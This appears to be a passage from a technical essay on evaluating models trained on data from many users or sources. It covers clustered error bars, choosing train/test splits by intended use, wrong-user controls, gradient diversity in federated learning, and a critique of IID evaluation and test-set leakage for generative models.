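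Chance alone would produce a gap of 6.5 points between the average and the 10th percentile, but removing this noise narrows the 18.1-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Independent sources of variation add as variances, not as standard deviations, so subtracting 6.5 from 18.1 would wrongly attribute a third of the gap to chance.

These figures also give a ρ of about 0.09 for the Amazon model's correctness. The 95% interval for its average accuracy is therefore about ±0.8 points, compared with ±0.3 if the 100,050 test reviews were treated as independent. The 2.8-point drop from familiar to unseen reviewers has an interval of about ±1.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to which reviewers happened to be in each group.

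The bootstrap, which redraws the test examples at random many times and recalculates the result, needs a correction before it can put a reliable interval around the spread, because each redrawing adds noise of its own. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with 50 examples each and the same true accuracy. In 1,000 repetitions, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even when the noise was subtracted once. When the noise from the redrawing was subtracted as well, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. On census data, the same correction removed differences between races and between age groups that had seemed certain in how often a classifier recognised high earners.

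Noise also affects which people the model seems least accurate for. A developer who wants to study those people can choose them using half of each person's test reviews and measure the model's accuracy on the other half.

### Matching the split to the use

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and concludes that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. For fine-tuning on data from many sources, there are three common cases.

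| Who will use the model | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| People in the training data | Each person's most recent examples |
| New people on the same platform | All the examples of randomly chosen people |
| People on a new platform | All the examples from whole platforms |

*LongLaMP* (2024), a benchmark for writing long texts in a person's style, offers separate splits for known users and new users. For known users, it tests on each person's latest post and trains on an earlier one. A random split would let the model train on posts written after the test post, which no deployed model can do. If new users may be unlike the old ones, a developer can hold out small, isolated groups of people, as Tan and colleagues did.

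There is strong evidence from medicine that the choice of split matters. Saeb and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the phone sensors of 30 people. With a random split, its error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they held out whole people, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. For simulated patients, where they could calculate the true error on new people, holding out whole people gave a much closer estimate. Almost half of the published studies they reviewed had used random splits.

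*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains an objection to this advice. Little argues that a person's measurements can be independent of one another once we know who the person is, in which case a random split is valid and holding out people is not. Holding out people then makes the training and test sets come from different distributions, and the model may do badly because it never saw part of the pattern it needed.

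Little's argument holds if the model will serve the same 30 people. But a model for new patients will not have been trained on their part of the pattern either, so those patients would experience the loss that Little attributes to the split. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who the future users are, which cannot be determined from the data.

Little also warns that if all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age under any split, and even holding out whole people will not expose this. Little recommends trying both splits and investigating any unexpected difference. In the same article, Varoquaux advises against testing on one person at a time, because such small test sets give unreliable estimates, and suggests holding out 10% to 20% of the data.

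One run can measure generalisation both to new sources and to new examples from the training sources. Yuan and colleagues, for example, hold out a fifth of the sources, then a fifth of the examples from each remaining source. Accuracy on the held-out examples from the training sources minus accuracy on the held-out sources estimates the participation gap. In federated training, the gap was 0.3 points on each of two text tasks, predicting the next character in Shakespeare and the next word on Stack Overflow, and 3.0 points on a set of photographs with 100 classes.

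The two test sets still contain different people, and one group's examples may be harder. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) removes this problem by dividing 323 users into two halves, training a model on each half and testing both models on everyone, so that each user counts once as familiar and once as new. Accuracy was 78.4% for familiar users and 73.8% for new ones. Both figures cover the same users, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. However, each model trains on only half of the users, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be with all of them.

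### Whether a source-aware model uses the source

A source-aware model can beat a pooled one just because it receives extra text. A wrong-user control tests for this by giving the model another user's information. The resulting drop in performance measures how much the model relies on information specific to the correct user.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, the model reads a user's history before making a prediction. For new users, replacing the history with a random person's reduced accuracy a great deal, but replacing it with a similar person's reduced it so little that the intervals for the drop included zero. So much of the benefit seems to come from knowing what kind of user someone is, though the intervals don't rule out a small benefit from the user's own history.

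A separate trial on tagging films, with one training run and 692 queries from new users, showed even less benefit from matching the history to the user. Accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. Having a history raised accuracy by about five points, but whose history it was hardly mattered. The history may have helped by showing the model how people use the tags.

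The control also shows when a model uses a description merely to identify a user. When each user was paired with the same similar person's history throughout training, accuracy was 78.9%, close to the 79.4% with their own. Giving those models the users' real histories then lowered accuracy to 76.1%. The models had learned to associate each user with the wrong history, much as Orlikowski and colleagues' model used demographic profiles to identify individual annotators.

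### Data that stay with their owners

In federated learning, the clients can calculate gradients at the same weights, and the server can compute their gradient diversity, which is low when the gradients agree. This takes one exchange and no training. It also works when privacy rules let the server see only sums, because gradient diversity can be computed from the sum of the gradients and the sum of their squared lengths. Each client therefore sends just one number in addition to its gradient.

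Gradient diversity needs a baseline because small clients have noisy gradients even when their data are IID. Ten clients with identical gradients would have a diversity of 0.1. If they instead draw different samples from the same distribution, and the noise in each gradient has nine times the expected squared length of the shared gradient, the expected squared lengths give a diversity of about 0.53. A developer could easily mistake this increase for disagreement between clients. Even real disagreement may be harmless, as when clients with equal curvatures drift apart and their movements cancel.

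Comparing training on the original partition with training on a shuffled control partition measures the harm from heterogeneity directly. The control applies the IID control from the simulated experiments to real clients' data, shuffling examples across clients while keeping the number each client holds the same.

Shuffling requires someone to hold all the data, which federated learning is designed to avoid. Possible substitutes are data from a group of clients who agree to share, or public text with user names. A Dirichlet partition is a weaker substitute because its parameter α controls only label skew. The shuffled control also cannot detect posterior drift that harms pooled training as much as federated training.

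### The case against IID evaluation of generative models

All of these measurements assume that test examples are sampled from some population, such as future reviews or future users. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that for generative models the IID framework is "broken beyond repair". In their view, people want these models to handle tasks unlike any the models have seen, so test examples should deliberately differ from the training data. They add that a chatbot's outputs depend on its earlier outputs, and that there are too many possible texts to test whether two distributions are the same.

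Their main practical concern is leakage, where a model has already seen the test data. Every major language model they had tested had learned the contents of standard test sets from Kaggle, a competition platform, in detail. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network, and relying on competitions with new tasks. Most of them work at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

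The argument for excluding test examples that resemble the training data is strongest for general tests of ability, such as mathematics problems, where recalling an answer does not demonstrate ability. It is weaker for a model fine-tuned on product reviews to rate more product reviews. Suppose 60% of future reviews resemble the training data, and the model rates 80% of those correctly and 60% of the others. Its accuracy in use will be 72%, but its accuracy on a test that excludes familiar-looking reviews would be 60%. Such a test is an adversarial split, and its weakness is that it does not represent any particular population.

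Addressing the other objections requires a better sampling unit. The turns of a conversation depend on one another, but a developer can sample whole conversations, or all of a user's conversations, and use clustered error bars. A developer who splits a dataset in half at random doesn't need to test whether the halves have the same distribution. Feedback is harder to handle, because users may change what they write in response to the model, and old conversations won't contain that change.

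Tests built from new tasks also need a sampling assumption. A score on 50 new problems predicts performance on the next 50 only if both sets come from the same population, an assumption Miller states explicitly.

The warning about leakage does apply to fine-tuning. A source-disjoint split keeps the test reviewers out of the fine-tuning data, but their reviews may have been in the public text used to pre-train the model. One competition that Sculley and colleagues describe avoids this by freezing the submitted models for three months and testing them on software problems reported in that time. Someone fine-tuning a review model can do the same by fixing its weights and scoring it on the reviews that arrive afterwards, with separate results for old and new customers.
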